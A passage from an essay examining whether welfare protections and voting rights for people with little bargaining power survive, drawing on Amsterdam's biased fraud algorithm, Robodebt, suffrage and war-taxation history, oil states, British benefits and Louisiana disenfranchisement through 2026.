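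Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, past benefits and the number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers trained it on 3,400 earlier investigations and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, adds that an investigator first had to confirm that a flagged application deserved a closer look, and that another employee made the final decision.

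The first version failed its bias test anyway. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on several measures of fairness, using the code and results its journalists obtained.

| Measure for the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
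| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share with nothing to investigate among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to foreigners by the first three measures but unfair to Dutch people by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. The measures conflict because the data contained a higher share of problem applications among foreigners, and when groups differ in this way, narrowing one gap tends to widen another. Some of the difference may also have come from past caseworkers' judgments, which the model learned to copy.

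The city chose to equalize the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It retrained the model, giving less weight to problem applications from people with non-Western nationality and more to those from people with Western nationality. The gap almost disappeared, though the model became less fair to full-time parents. In 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners. It also sent more people to investigators and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding real problems.

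The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. The reversed bias is less well explained. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have struggled to justify a biased algorithm, and that other parties would have been right to criticize him.

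The city had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to using its caseworkers, who were also biased and wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often than others. The city's Participation Council, which included people on benefits, had asked it to stop the project in 2022, but the city overrode them. The members' main objection was that scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Testing for bias could not settle whether the city should treat applicants as suspects at all.

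Still, Amsterdam is the best evidence here against the idea that institutions always fail poor people. The city looked for bias, published what it was doing, gave outsiders the code and stopped before the harm spread. Groot Wassink also expected to answer to an elected council for the results, which probably made stopping easier.

Other governments have carried on with less scrutiny. France's benefits agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In Denmark, a contractor that helped develop fraud-control algorithms cited confidentiality when researchers asked about its work, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In Britain, the department that runs Universal Credit also uses an algorithm to select housing benefit claims for checks, and the scheme continued into 2025. In a pilot, 64% of the claims it marked as high risk involved a wrong payment.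 According to official figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the share was only 37% in 2020–21, 34% in 2021–22 and 37% in 2022–23. Over those three years, councils checked more than 200,000 people whose payments were correct.

A hit rate of about one in three may still be much better than choosing people at random, and a check is not an accusation. But the checks took up claimants' time and worried them, and the department kept using the algorithm after it had performed far worse than in the pilot. A formal right to challenge a decision does little to reassure claimants. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions.

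### Who put things right, and whether they would still be there

Defenders of today's institutions can fairly reply that both countries exposed and partly repaired the harm their governments had done. Robodebt's victims got their money back, a judge questioned ministers in public, and a Dutch government resigned over its treatment of people who were mostly poor and often could not vote in national elections. In a country without courts or a free press, both schemes might still be running. Scandals are also a poor guide to how often institutions fail, because nobody investigates the millions of payments that arrive correctly each month.

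The repair was slow, however. Australian officials knew of the legal problem in 2014, five years before they gave up averaging, and the inquiry reported nearly four years after that. The Dutch Ombudsman criticized the treatment of about 230 families in 2017, but most of the public learned of the scandal two years later. Young's appeal succeeded, but too late to help her. A person living from one payment to the next can lose a home in a few months.

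Individual appeals also addressed only a small part of the problem. In *Don't feel sorry for politicians & bureaucrats who facilitated unlawful robodebt scheme*, Bill Shorten, a former minister, counts 19,780 internal reviews and 4,339 appeals to the tribunal over Robodebt. More than 400,000 people were affected, so there was fewer than one internal review for every twenty people and about one appeal for every hundred. Most people paid, perhaps because they assumed the government's sums were right. They got their money back because others took up the matter on everyone's behalf.

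In Australia those people were mainly tribunal members, legal aid lawyers, journalists and opposition politicians. The Royal Commission came only after voters changed the government in 2022, in an election that was about many issues besides Robodebt. In the Netherlands a lawyer for some of the parents worked with reporters and two persistent members of parliament, one of whom belonged to a governing party. Most of them had some independent standing that the benefit recipients lacked, such as a seat in parliament, a newspaper to publish in or a license to practice law.

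A government can weaken such people without AI. An earlier Australian government had abolished the Administrative Review Council, which might have noticed the illegality, and according to Crikey the government later got rid of the tribunal members who had ruled against averaging. A small group that controlled the administration and faced no serious rival could go much further, appointing every tribunal member and funding no legal aid. Journalists might still find out what had happened, but nobody they told would be able to do anything about it.

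It is less clear how much would change if AI replaced ordinary officials, since human officials carried out Robodebt for years. Researchers have begun to test whether AI models refuse orders of this kind, but many humans are a low standard to compare them with. But the officials left evidence. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The Commission could trace the removal of the word "averaging" partly because people had emailed one another about it and could later be made to explain themselves. AI systems might keep fuller records than officials do, but that would help only if somebody outside the government could demand to see them.

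Robodebt was also clumsy. Its online service worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and the scheme never produced the expected savings. A capable AI system could have answered every call politely, at almost no cost, and still left the debts in place. Better technology might also have caught the error on the first day, if the people in charge had wanted to know about it.

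The NACC considers that Australia has since carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations for improving the processes involved. But in March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for a law to govern automated decisions by the public service, more than six years after the government stopped averaging people's incomes.

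## Does protection follow bargaining power?

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal show how governments can treat people with little leverage, but they do not show whether more leverage would have protected them. To find out, researchers have to compare times and places where ordinary people had different amounts of leverage. If protection depends on bargaining power, people should have gained votes and benefits when rulers feared or needed them, and gained less, or lost what they had, when rulers did not.

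### Revolutions in other countries

The threat of revolution is hard to measure. A bad harvest or a burst of new ideas could cause both riots and reform, so when a country extends the vote after riots, we can't conclude that the riots were responsible. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) gets around this problem by looking at revolutions abroad. English newspapers reported the Paris revolution of July 1830 on August 3. Nothing in Britain had caused it, but British radicals could learn from it what was possible, and British ministers could see what might happen to them.

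Aidt and Jensen studied 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938. Each additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds that a country would pass a major reform that year. These estimates control for national income, schooling, war and several other influences. The effect also weakened with distance, as we would expect if rulers were judging the danger to themselves. In one set of estimates, a revolution in a capital 300 km away was associated with a rise of about 2.8 points, compared with about half a point for one 1,500 km away.

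The main weakness of this evidence is that revolutions came in waves, so their effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that swept Europe in 1830 or 1848. Fixed differences between countries and between years account for 98% of the variation in the simplest measure of threat. When Aidt and Jensen remove everything common to a given year, they have to rely on each country's distance from the revolutions, and their estimate stays about the same size but becomes less certain. Liberal ideas may also have traveled more easily between neighbors. Accounting for the number of liberal writers living in each country, or in exile from it, did not change the result, but this is a crude measure of ideas. Aidt and Jensen also accept that a revolution abroad may have helped reformers inside the elite win an argument without frightening the elite as a whole.

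Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) used worldwide data and also concluded that poorer men won the vote through revolutionary threats, while women mostly got it because parties competed for their support. The economist Roger Congleton, quoted in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, objects that no country had a large revolt before every reform, and that many large demonstrations had no obvious effect.

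The threat posed by farm workers in the Swing Riots of 1830 helped to win the vote for people who were better off than the rioters. Aidt and colleagues found that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. To separate the riots' effect from that of local conditions, they used the roads along which the unrest spread. They estimate that without the riots the reform-minded parties would have had no majority, and the Reform Act of 1832 would probably have failed. But according to *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022), the Act raised the share of men with the vote only from 11.8% to 17.4%. Most farm workers did not get the vote until 1884.

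Rulers could also answer a threat with force. In Aidt and Jensen's theory, rulers who expect a revolt compare the cost of putting it down, σ, with what democracy would cost them every year from then on. If that yearly loss is L, and w is again the weight they give to next year, they prefer to extend the vote when

σ > L/(1 − w).

If democracy would cost them 20 a year and w is 0.9, the right-hand side is 200. Rulers who would have to spend 300 on repression extend the vote, but if automated police cut that to 50, they would meet the same threat with force. The historical evidence comes from a time when repression was often expensive, and Aidt and Jensen could measure repression only roughly, by the share of public spending that went to police and defense. They also found that elites reformed less in response to threats where incomes were more unequal. The Gini coefficients in their data run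 from 0.47 to 0.56, far below the 0.95 that Trammell and Patel think full automation might bring.

### What elites had to gain

Elites may also have wanted more voters out of self-interest. In a small electorate, politicians could win by giving jobs and other personal favors to the voters they needed. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that this left many members of the elite worse off. Suppose a politician has 100 to spend on 100 voters. He can give 51 of them almost 2 each, or build drains worth 1.5 to everybody, and the favors win him the election. With 1,000 voters, the same money would give a majority only about 0.2 each, so he would do better to build the drains. A member of the small electorate who doesn't know whether he will be among the 51 can expect 1 on average from favors and 1.5 from drains, so he has a selfish reason to let more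 people vote.

British cities badly needed drains. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 in the 1830s. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, largely because they built sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Spending on the poor, however, fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. This counts against the view that the elite was buying off the poor, although unions gained legal recognition after 1867 and probably pushed up wages. Lizzeri and Persico present their explanation as adding to the one based on the threat of revolution, not replacing it. Their evidence is mainly the order of events in one country, and Basu and colleagues think they have cause and effect backwards, and that new voters wanted public services and got them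 after winning the vote.

The poor got clean water partly because the rich could catch their diseases. The statistician William Farr noted in 1838 that epidemics from the east end of London traveled to the west. People can benefit from this kind of shared interest without bargaining, but only while the rich live close enough to be at risk.

The elite also disagreed about reform. Basu and colleagues used 300 parliamentary votes from 1830 to 1918 to estimate the share of men each member of Parliament wanted to give the vote. From the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberals favored a share more than 50 percentage points higher than otherwise similar Conservatives did. Regardless of party, members from very unequal constituencies favored a share 10 to 20 points lower than members from very equal ones. Parliamentary votes are an imperfect guide to what members privately wanted, since party leaders could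 influence how members voted.

Ziblatt's *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* argues that whether democracy took hold depended on how well the parties of the rich could compete. Harvard Magazine's *Review of Daniel Ziblatt, “Conservative Political Parties”* says that British Conservatives built clubs and local organizations before most workers could vote, and then did very well in the two decades after 1884. German conservatives had a weak party, held on to power through manipulated and unequal elections, and resisted even small reforms. British government bond prices swung sharply around the reform of 1832 but barely moved around those of 1867 and 1884, which Ziblatt takes as a sign that the rich had stopped worrying. The reviewer finds the theory less convincing for the rest of western Europe, where democracy mostly failed in poorer countries and the Catholic Church often opposed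 it.

On this account, rich owners of AI might tolerate elections they expected to win. Voters would have some protection as long as the owners' party could still lose.

### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

Rulers have also needed ordinary people to fight for them. Von Knebel notes that most European laws on universal suffrage date from around the time of major wars. In Basu and colleagues' data, many Conservatives came to accept votes for all men only with the First World War. Aidt and Jensen found that being at war was associated with a rise of three to four percentage points in the share of men who could vote, though it didn't help predict when countries passed reforms.

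Technology largely determined how many soldiers rulers could use. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compared the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000, using 443 observations, each of one country in one year of war. Before railways, armies fed themselves largely from the land they marched through, so an army of several million would have starved. France first made major use of railways in war in 1859. After that, armies were about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population under arms rose by about two percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6%. The French Revolution, with its idea of a nation in arms, had no clear effect on army size across the great powers.

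After 1970, as missiles became more accurate, the share of people under arms fell back to roughly what it had been before the railways. Onorato and colleagues are more cautious about this result, because they have few war years after 1970 and can't rule out that countries with cruise missiles had other reasons for keeping smaller armies. If they are right, the military importance that ordinary people gained from railways was lost to accurate missiles within little more than a century.

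Mass mobilization for war seems to have raised taxes on the rich. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that it led people to demand higher taxes on the wealthy. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) covers top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. Among countries that mobilized for the First World War, the average top rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63%, according to The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*. Michigan Radio reports that the American top rate was 7% before the war and 77% at its peak. Extending the vote alone seems to have had much less effect. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012), a study of two centuries of inheritance taxes, found little evidence that extending the vote raised them and very strong evidence that mass mobilization did.

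Scheve and Stasavage explain wartime taxes on the rich mainly by beliefs about fairness, although the pattern looks like good evidence for the bargaining view. People thought that if poor men had to risk their lives, rich men should at least give up some money. In the Freeman Spogli Institute interview *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve says that the countries in the worst financial trouble did not tax the rich most, and that democracies responded more strongly than other states. Many of the taxes also continued after the soldiers had gone home and could no longer win anything by refusing to fight.

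The main weakness of these comparisons is that countries with mass armies also ran up huge debts, which they had to repay. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing places within Britain, since the national debt affected them all. It matches the home addresses of more than 839,000 British war dead to parliamentary constituencies. For each additional percentage point of local conscripts who had died, left-wing parties won about 0.47 points more of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from the places with the most deaths were also more likely to support taxes that fell on the rich, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives. One Labour member told Parliament in 1920 that the masses had already paid "largely in blood and tears".

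Places that lost more men may have differed in other ways, and debt probably raised taxes too, as Tchaouchev accepts. Grief didn't always help the left, since another study found that German towns with more war dead gave more votes to the extreme right. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) used data on up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where they lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The owners of an automated economy would have far greater resources.

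The end of mass armies is a separate test of whether protection follows bargaining power. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, links the later fall in top tax rates to fading memories of the wars. Yet governments in rich countries now spend a larger share of national income on pensions, health care and benefits than they did in 1970. Ordinary people kept these protections after losing most of their military leverage, though they still had their jobs and votes.

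### Oil money

Oil-rich rentier states are the closest existing parallel to a government funded by AI. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income. But when comparing countries, it is easy to mistake a difference that predates oil for an effect of it. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there.

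Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), with some records going back to 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals, and in some tests they became slightly more democratic.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that averaging over such a long period hides a change in who received the oil money. Foreign companies took much of the profit until the 1970s, when most oil-exporting governments nationalized the industry. They split Haber and Menaldo's data at about 1980 and found that oil hindered moves to democracy in the later period. This fits the bargaining view well, because on that view oil matters only through the income it gives the government. The evidence would be stronger if Andersen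 and Ross had chosen the dividing date before anyone had seen the data.

In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were about 9 points above the general trend among these countries, on a 100-point scale. The rise was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980 and about 8 points for those that peaked earlier, though the 8-point rise could have been chance. Government revenue fell by about 10% of national income within ten years, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive.

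Something else that happened around the same time as the peaks may explain the higher scores, although Andersen and colleagues consider this unlikely. Their largest estimate, a rise of about 20 points among big producers after 1980, depends on only six countries. The scores measure elections and political freedoms, so they don't show whether governments treated the poor any better. If the explanation is right, rulers became more accountable when they ran short of money, which might never happen to a government that gets its income from AI.

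### Norway and Kuwait

Norway, the usual example of an oil state that looks after its people, had given most men the vote by the end of the 1890s, more than seventy years before it began to produce oil. Norwegians could therefore choose the governments that decided what to do with the money, and Trammell and Ho note that the country's oil fund pays for public services. Norway shows that an established democracy can cope with sudden wealth, but its government has always needed its people and still depends on them to work and pay taxes.

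Kuwait comes closer. Its citizens, who make up about a third of the population, pay no income tax. They get free schooling and health care, help with housing and, in most cases, a government job. Foreigners do most of the other work and receive few of these benefits. Their right to live in Kuwait usually depends on an employer, and in July 2025 the government began requiring foreign employees of private companies to get their employer's permission before leaving the country.

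Kuwait therefore gives worse treatment to the people whose work it needs most. This is consistent with the bargaining view, because workers can be useful without having leverage. The economy would stop without foreign workers, but an employer can replace any one of them from abroad, and a worker who organizes a strike risks deportation. If AI left people with some useful work but made each of them easy to replace, their position could be similar.

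The generous treatment of citizens is harder to interpret. The state doesn't depend on their taxes, but the ruling family relies on them to staff the army, the police and the ministries, and has good reason to avoid unrest among them. Kuwait also had an elected parliament that could question ministers, until the emir suspended it in May 2024. Most citizens have kept their benefits since then, perhaps because the rulers feel obliged to them as fellow Kuwaitis. But those benefits aren't very secure, because the government can take citizenship away and has done so to tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

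### People who do no paid work

The strongest counterexample to the bargaining view, which Trammell and Ho raise, is that people who do little or no paid work receive large transfers. These people differ in how much they vote and how much sympathy they receive, so comparing their payments may show whether voting or sympathy matters more. Britain is a convenient case because one national government sets most of the payments.

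| Group | Votes | Public sympathy | Treatment in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | Most vote | High | The state pension has risen by at least 2.5% every year since 2012 |
| Disabled people | They can vote, but are a minority | High, mixed with suspicion of fraud | The main disability benefits escaped a freeze on other benefits from 2016 to 2020 |
| Children | None, though their parents can vote | High | The same freeze applied to child benefit |
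| Convicted prisoners | Almost none can vote | Low | They get food, shelter and health care, but lose their state pension while in prison |

Pensioners and children both attract sympathy, so the difference in how the government has treated them suggests that votes matter. A payment that rises by 2.5% a year is 10% higher after four years, while a frozen one buys less each year. The government also stopped most low-income families from claiming extra support for a third or later child born after April 2017, and did not decide to end this rule until November 2025. By contrast, it took winter fuel payments away from most pensioners in 2024 and restored them to most of those people within a year.

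The treatment of disabled people in Britain suggests that sympathy can also protect a group. The Welfare Reform and Work Act 2016 froze most benefits for people of working age, including many who were unemployed or badly paid, but exempted the main disability benefits. Unemployed and low-paid people together have plenty of votes, so numbers alone can't explain why disabled people did better. Sympathy has limits, though. In July 2025 the government dropped planned cuts to a disability benefit after many of its own members of Parliament rebelled, but it still went ahead with roughly halving the health supplement in Universal Credit for most new claimants. Existing claimants were safe from that cut, but someone who became disabled a year later might not have been.

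British pensioners who live abroad make a closer comparison. Those who retire to Australia or Canada have paid the same contributions as their neighbors who stayed in Britain, but the government doesn't raise their pensions each year. It does raise pensions for people who retire to the United States or the European Union, because international agreements require it, and the other governments could complain if Britain broke those agreements. Until 2024, both groups lost their British vote after 15 years away, so losing the vote doesn't explain why the government treats them differently.

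Prisoners are the hardest case to interpret because they lack both votes and sympathy. A pensioner who goes to prison loses his pension, even though his age and past contributions haven't changed. But the state keeps him alive and treats his illnesses. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976) that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs violates the Constitution. Prisons often fall short of this standard. Prisoners have some leverage because they can riot, but fear of riots seems a poor explanation for treating a dying man's cancer. Law and ordinary decency probably provide a low minimum of protection that bargaining power can't explain.

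Self-interest may explain much of the rest. Nearly everyone expects to grow old, and anyone might become disabled, so voters who support these payments are partly insuring themselves. Few voters expect to go to prison. Self-interest predicts the treatment of the four groups about as well as votes or sympathy do, and it may help explain why children did badly, since no voter will be a child again. If the owners of AI made the decisions alone, hardly any of them would expect to need such support.

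### What would settle the question

Pensioners, disabled people and children live among workers and voters who can act for them. Even Kuwaiti citizens have staffed an army and a civil service. These cases can show what happens to people who lack leverage in a society where others have plenty, but not what happens when nearly everyone lacks it. The franchise studies are also limited because they mostly explain how people gained protection rather than how they kept it. Protection can outlast its original cause, as public spending on benefits outlasted the mass army.

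No country yet provides a decisive test of the bargaining view. Its government would have to need neither its people's taxes nor their help with fighting and policing, and have no reason to fear elections or revolt. If such a country kept paying for people who could do nothing for the government, through an economic crisis and at least one change of ruler, that would be strong evidence against the bargaining view. Several such countries would be better evidence, since one might just have had two kind rulers. If most of them cut the payments soon after people lost their leverage, while laws and public sympathy stayed much the same, the bargaining view would be right.

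Evidence on a narrower question could come sooner. Automation will probably reduce revenue from wage taxes faster in some democracies than in others. Researchers could compare payments to people who cannot work, relative to national income, and see whether the biggest cuts come where governments have stopped relying on wage taxes. If payments there kept pace with national income, that would suggest that voters can protect people whose work nobody needs. Researchers would have to choose the countries and payments in advance, and account for governments that cut benefits only because their revenue fell before they found a way to tax AI.

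## Do written rights hold when their enforcers change sides?

People who expect law to outlast bargaining power assume that judges and officials will keep applying rules after the original reasons for them have gone, partly because the strong rely on the same rules among themselves. A good test would keep a law's wording the same and change only the people who enforce it, and the southern United States came close to this after the Civil War. The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, and the Fifteenth (1870) forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race. The wording of both is unchanged. Federal soldiers and prosecutors enforced them for several years, hardly anyone did for most of the next eighty, and federal officials resumed enforcement in the 1960s.

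### How Louisiana's Black voters disappeared

During Reconstruction (1865 to 1877), when the federal government remade the defeated Southern states, Black men there voted in large numbers and about 2,000 held public office. The results were largely what Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict. *Slavery, Reconstruction, and Bureaucratic Capacity in the American South* (2020) finds that under federal oversight, taxes per person were higher in counties where slavery had been more extensive. Some of the money paid for public schools, which most Black children had never had.

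In 1877 President Hayes withdrew the last troops guarding southern statehouses. Many northern Republicans had tired of the effort to protect Black voters in the South. A bill for federal supervision of elections failed in the Senate in 1891, and three years later Congress repealed most of the laws that had protected those voters. By the late 1890s the Republican Party was winning national elections comfortably without the South.

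Black voting in Louisiana did not collapse until twenty years after the troops left. *The Louisiana Story* describes riots and violence at the elections of 1878 and 1884, and reports that Black members of one parish's governing body had to resign at gunpoint in 1879. Yet Black voters still slightly outnumbered white voters on the state's rolls in 1888, though registration did not guarantee an honest count.

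| Registered voters in Louisiana | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 126,884 | 127,923 |
| 1897 | 164,088 | about 130,300 |
| January 1, 1898 | 74,133 | 12,902 |
| 1900 | 125,437 | 5,320 |

Most of the fall in Black voter registration came before the 1898 state constitution, though Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day May 12, 1898* attributes all of it to that document. About nine tenths of the Black voters had left the rolls by January 1 of that year, before the convention met. The legislature had passed a stricter registration law in 1896 and made everyone register again, which also removed more than half of the white voters.

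The constitution then brought many of the white voters back. It required a man to be able to read and write or to own property in order to vote, but it exempted men who could have voted at the start of 1867 and their descendants. Black men in the South could not yet vote at that date, as History Matters points out. Between January 1898 and 1900, white registration rose by 69% and Black registration fell by another 59%. By 1922 the state had 598 registered voters of color, according to 64 Parishes, and no Black person sat in its legislature again until 1967.

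The exemption did not mention race, because the Fifteenth Amendment forbade that. Thomas Semmes, who headed the convention's judiciary committee, said the aim was white supremacy "to the extent to which it could be legally and Constitutionally done". The amendment limited the delegates to rules that looked neutral, and their poll tax kept many poor white men from voting too. But the delegates could get what they wanted without repealing the amendment, which would have been almost impossible. They put their constitution into force without asking the voters to approve it.

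### *Giles v. Harris*

Alabama adopted a similar constitution in 1901. Until the end of 1902, its registrars could enroll men of "good character" for life. Later applicants faced much harder tests. Jackson Giles, a Black federal employee in Montgomery who had voted for about thirty years, sued for himself and more than 5,000 others the registrars had turned away. He asked the federal courts to order the registrars to enroll them all.

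In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to order that Giles be registered to vote. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted, for the sake of argument, that Alabama had designed its system to keep Black men from voting, but he gave two reasons for not intervening. If the whole system was a fraud on the Constitution, the Court could not cure it by adding one more name to a fraudulent list. And if most white people in Alabama were determined to stop Black men from voting, a court order would be "an empty form" unless the Court was ready to supervise the elections itself. Holmes told Giles to look to the people of the state or to the political branches of the federal government. But the people of the state had taken away his vote, and without it he had little influence on the federal government.

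Giles then sued for damages, an option Holmes had seemed to leave open. The Alabama courts reasoned that if the board of registrars was unconstitutional, it had no power to register Giles and so could not have harmed him by refusing. In 1904 the Supreme Court let that decision stand. The law professor Pildes considers *Giles v. Harris* the decisive turning point at which the Court removed democracy from the agenda of constitutional law for most of the twentieth century.

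Salib and Goldstein are probably right that judges rarely ignore a text because they dislike it. The judges in these cases did not have to, since they could find a procedural reason to leave Giles without a remedy. But a braver Court might not have made much difference. In 1915 the Court struck down Oklahoma's version of the 1867 exemption. Louisiana later replaced its own version with a test that required applicants to interpret a passage of the constitution to a registrar's satisfaction. *The Louisiana Story* reports that from 1910 to 1944 Black registration there never rose above 1% of those who might have qualified. Holmes's second reason therefore seems to have been an accurate prediction, though it was poor law.

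### What happened to schools and public spending

*Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) estimates the effects of the poll taxes and literacy tests that Southern states adopted at different times. It compares neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which tended to have similar soil, crops and people, when only one of the two states restricted voting. The restrictions lowered total turnout by 8–22%. The number of teachers per child in Black schools fell by 10–23%, with no significant change in white schools.

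Farmland in the affected counties became 3.5% more valuable, although their Black population fell by 4%. Naidu uses an economic model to estimate that Black workers as a group lost at least 15% of their annual income and that landowners gained 12%. These estimates depend on the model, so they are less certain than the figures for schools. States that restricted voting may also have passed other discriminatory laws around the same time, and a comparison across a border cannot fully separate the effects of those laws from the effects of the voting restrictions. But something that hurt the whole county, such as a bad cotton price, would not easily explain why only Black schools suffered.

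The landowners needed Black workers throughout this period. As in Kuwait, being needed did not protect people who had no good way to act together, and it gave employers a reason to keep them poor. Black families' main remaining leverage was moving away, which some did. The owners of an automated economy would not have this motive to exploit people, but they would also have less reason to care if people left.

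Elites also protected themselves against a future return of the Black vote. *Slavery, Reconstruction, and Bureaucratic Capacity in the American South* argues that they won over poorer white people and weakened the bureaucracy, which made it harder for any later government to tax the elites. Defenders of law and habit rely heavily on officials who follow existing rules, but here those in power reduced what such officials could do.

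The federal government changed sides again in the 1960s. In *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), it sued Louisiana over its voting rules, and a federal court ruled against the state's interpretation test. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 then suspended literacy tests across much of the South and allowed federal examiners to register voters. NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012) reports that less than 8% of Black adults in Mississippi were registered just before the Act, and that by 1967 more than half of Black adults were registered in every southern state.

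That article summarizes a paper of the same name in which Cascio and Washington (2012) examine what the new voters received. Seven of the eleven southern states had used literacy tests. In those states, Cascio and Washington compare how state aid changed over twenty years in counties with many Black residents and in counties with few. They then subtract the same difference in the southern states without tests. If aid to heavily Black counties had grown 30 percentage points faster than aid to other counties in the states with tests, and 10 points faster in the rest, they would attribute 20 points to the end of the tests. This removes the effect of anything that helped heavily Black counties across the South, such as new federal programs.

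They find that state aid rose roughly in proportion to turnout, so a county whose turnout rose 10% got about 10% more aid. The money went to counties, and white officials still ran many of them, so the figure doesn't show how much reached Black residents. But the economic historian Wright finds that Black southerners' economic gains came first in towns and counties, where local governments decided how to spend the money.

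Together, the two studies are strong evidence that these voters' schools and services depended on the vote, and that the vote depended on somebody enforcing it. The Fifteenth Amendment had the same wording in 1903 and 1965, but by 1965 Black families who had moved north could vote there, both parties wanted their support, and the government could no longer ignore protests in the South.

The old wording still had some value, because Congress passed the Voting Rights Act under a power that the Fifteenth Amendment had given it in 1870. Without that power, the Act's supporters might have needed a new amendment, which any thirteen states could have blocked, and the former Confederacy had eleven. An unenforced right can make it easier for later generations to restore protection, but it did not help the children who went to school in Louisiana in 1910.

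A defender of the second view could also object that the test was unfair. The winners of a war had imposed the two amendments on white southerners, who never accepted them, and Reconstruction was too short to create habits that could survive it. The British claimant's right to appeal is part of a much older system that most people in her country accept. The objection is reasonable, and it makes the southern case better evidence about law than about political habit. The recent history of the Voting Rights Act is a better test of habit, because no senator voted against the Act when Congress last renewed it, in 2006.

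### The Voting Rights Act in 2026

On April 29, 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana election map that contained a second district with a Black majority. NPR's *The U.S. Supreme Court strikes another severe blow* (2026) explains that the Court left Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in place but changed what challengers must prove. They used to be able to win by showing that a map weakened minority votes. The Court ruled six to three that they must now show that its drafters intended to discriminate. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Leave Little of Voting Rights Act Left After New Ruling* counts this as the third time the Court has narrowed the Act in thirteen years.

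Supporters of the decision think the law should treat voters without regard to race, and the lawyer who brought the case said it moved the country closer to a "colorblind society". Critics reply that few legislators will admit to a racist motive. Louisiana's delegates were open about theirs in 1898, but today's mapmakers know that opponents may quote such statements in court. Even a finding of intent may not be enough to block a map. In June the Supreme Court let Alabama use one that a lower court had found intentionally discriminatory, as WKAR's *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (2026) reports. About a dozen states have their own voting rights acts, but these generally cover only state and local elections, and no state under Republican or divided control has passed one.

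Six southern states redrew their congressional maps after the ruling and eliminated districts where minorities were the majority. Republicans expected to gain seats in the November midterms but failed to in four of the six states, according to WashU's *Callais’ impact on voting rights extends beyond 2026 midterms* (2026). The election law professor Travis Crum attributes this partly to very high Black turnout in reaction to the ruling. Crum warns that turnout may fall back, and that states will draw their next maps after the 2030 census with little to restrain them.

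The comparison with 1898 has limits, since Black southerners can still register and vote in large numbers. But the first results fit the bargaining view better than the view that law lasts by itself. The legal protection became much weaker even though Congress had not repealed it, and voters limited the damage with the leverage they still had.

### Why unions and churches keep their rights better than individuals do

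The American South is one region with an unusual history. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) looked for a general pattern across 186 countries by comparing what each constitution promised on six political rights with how well the government respected them in practice. A simple comparison could mislead, because a government that means to respect a right is also more likely to write it down, so they used several statistical methods to allow for other differences between countries.

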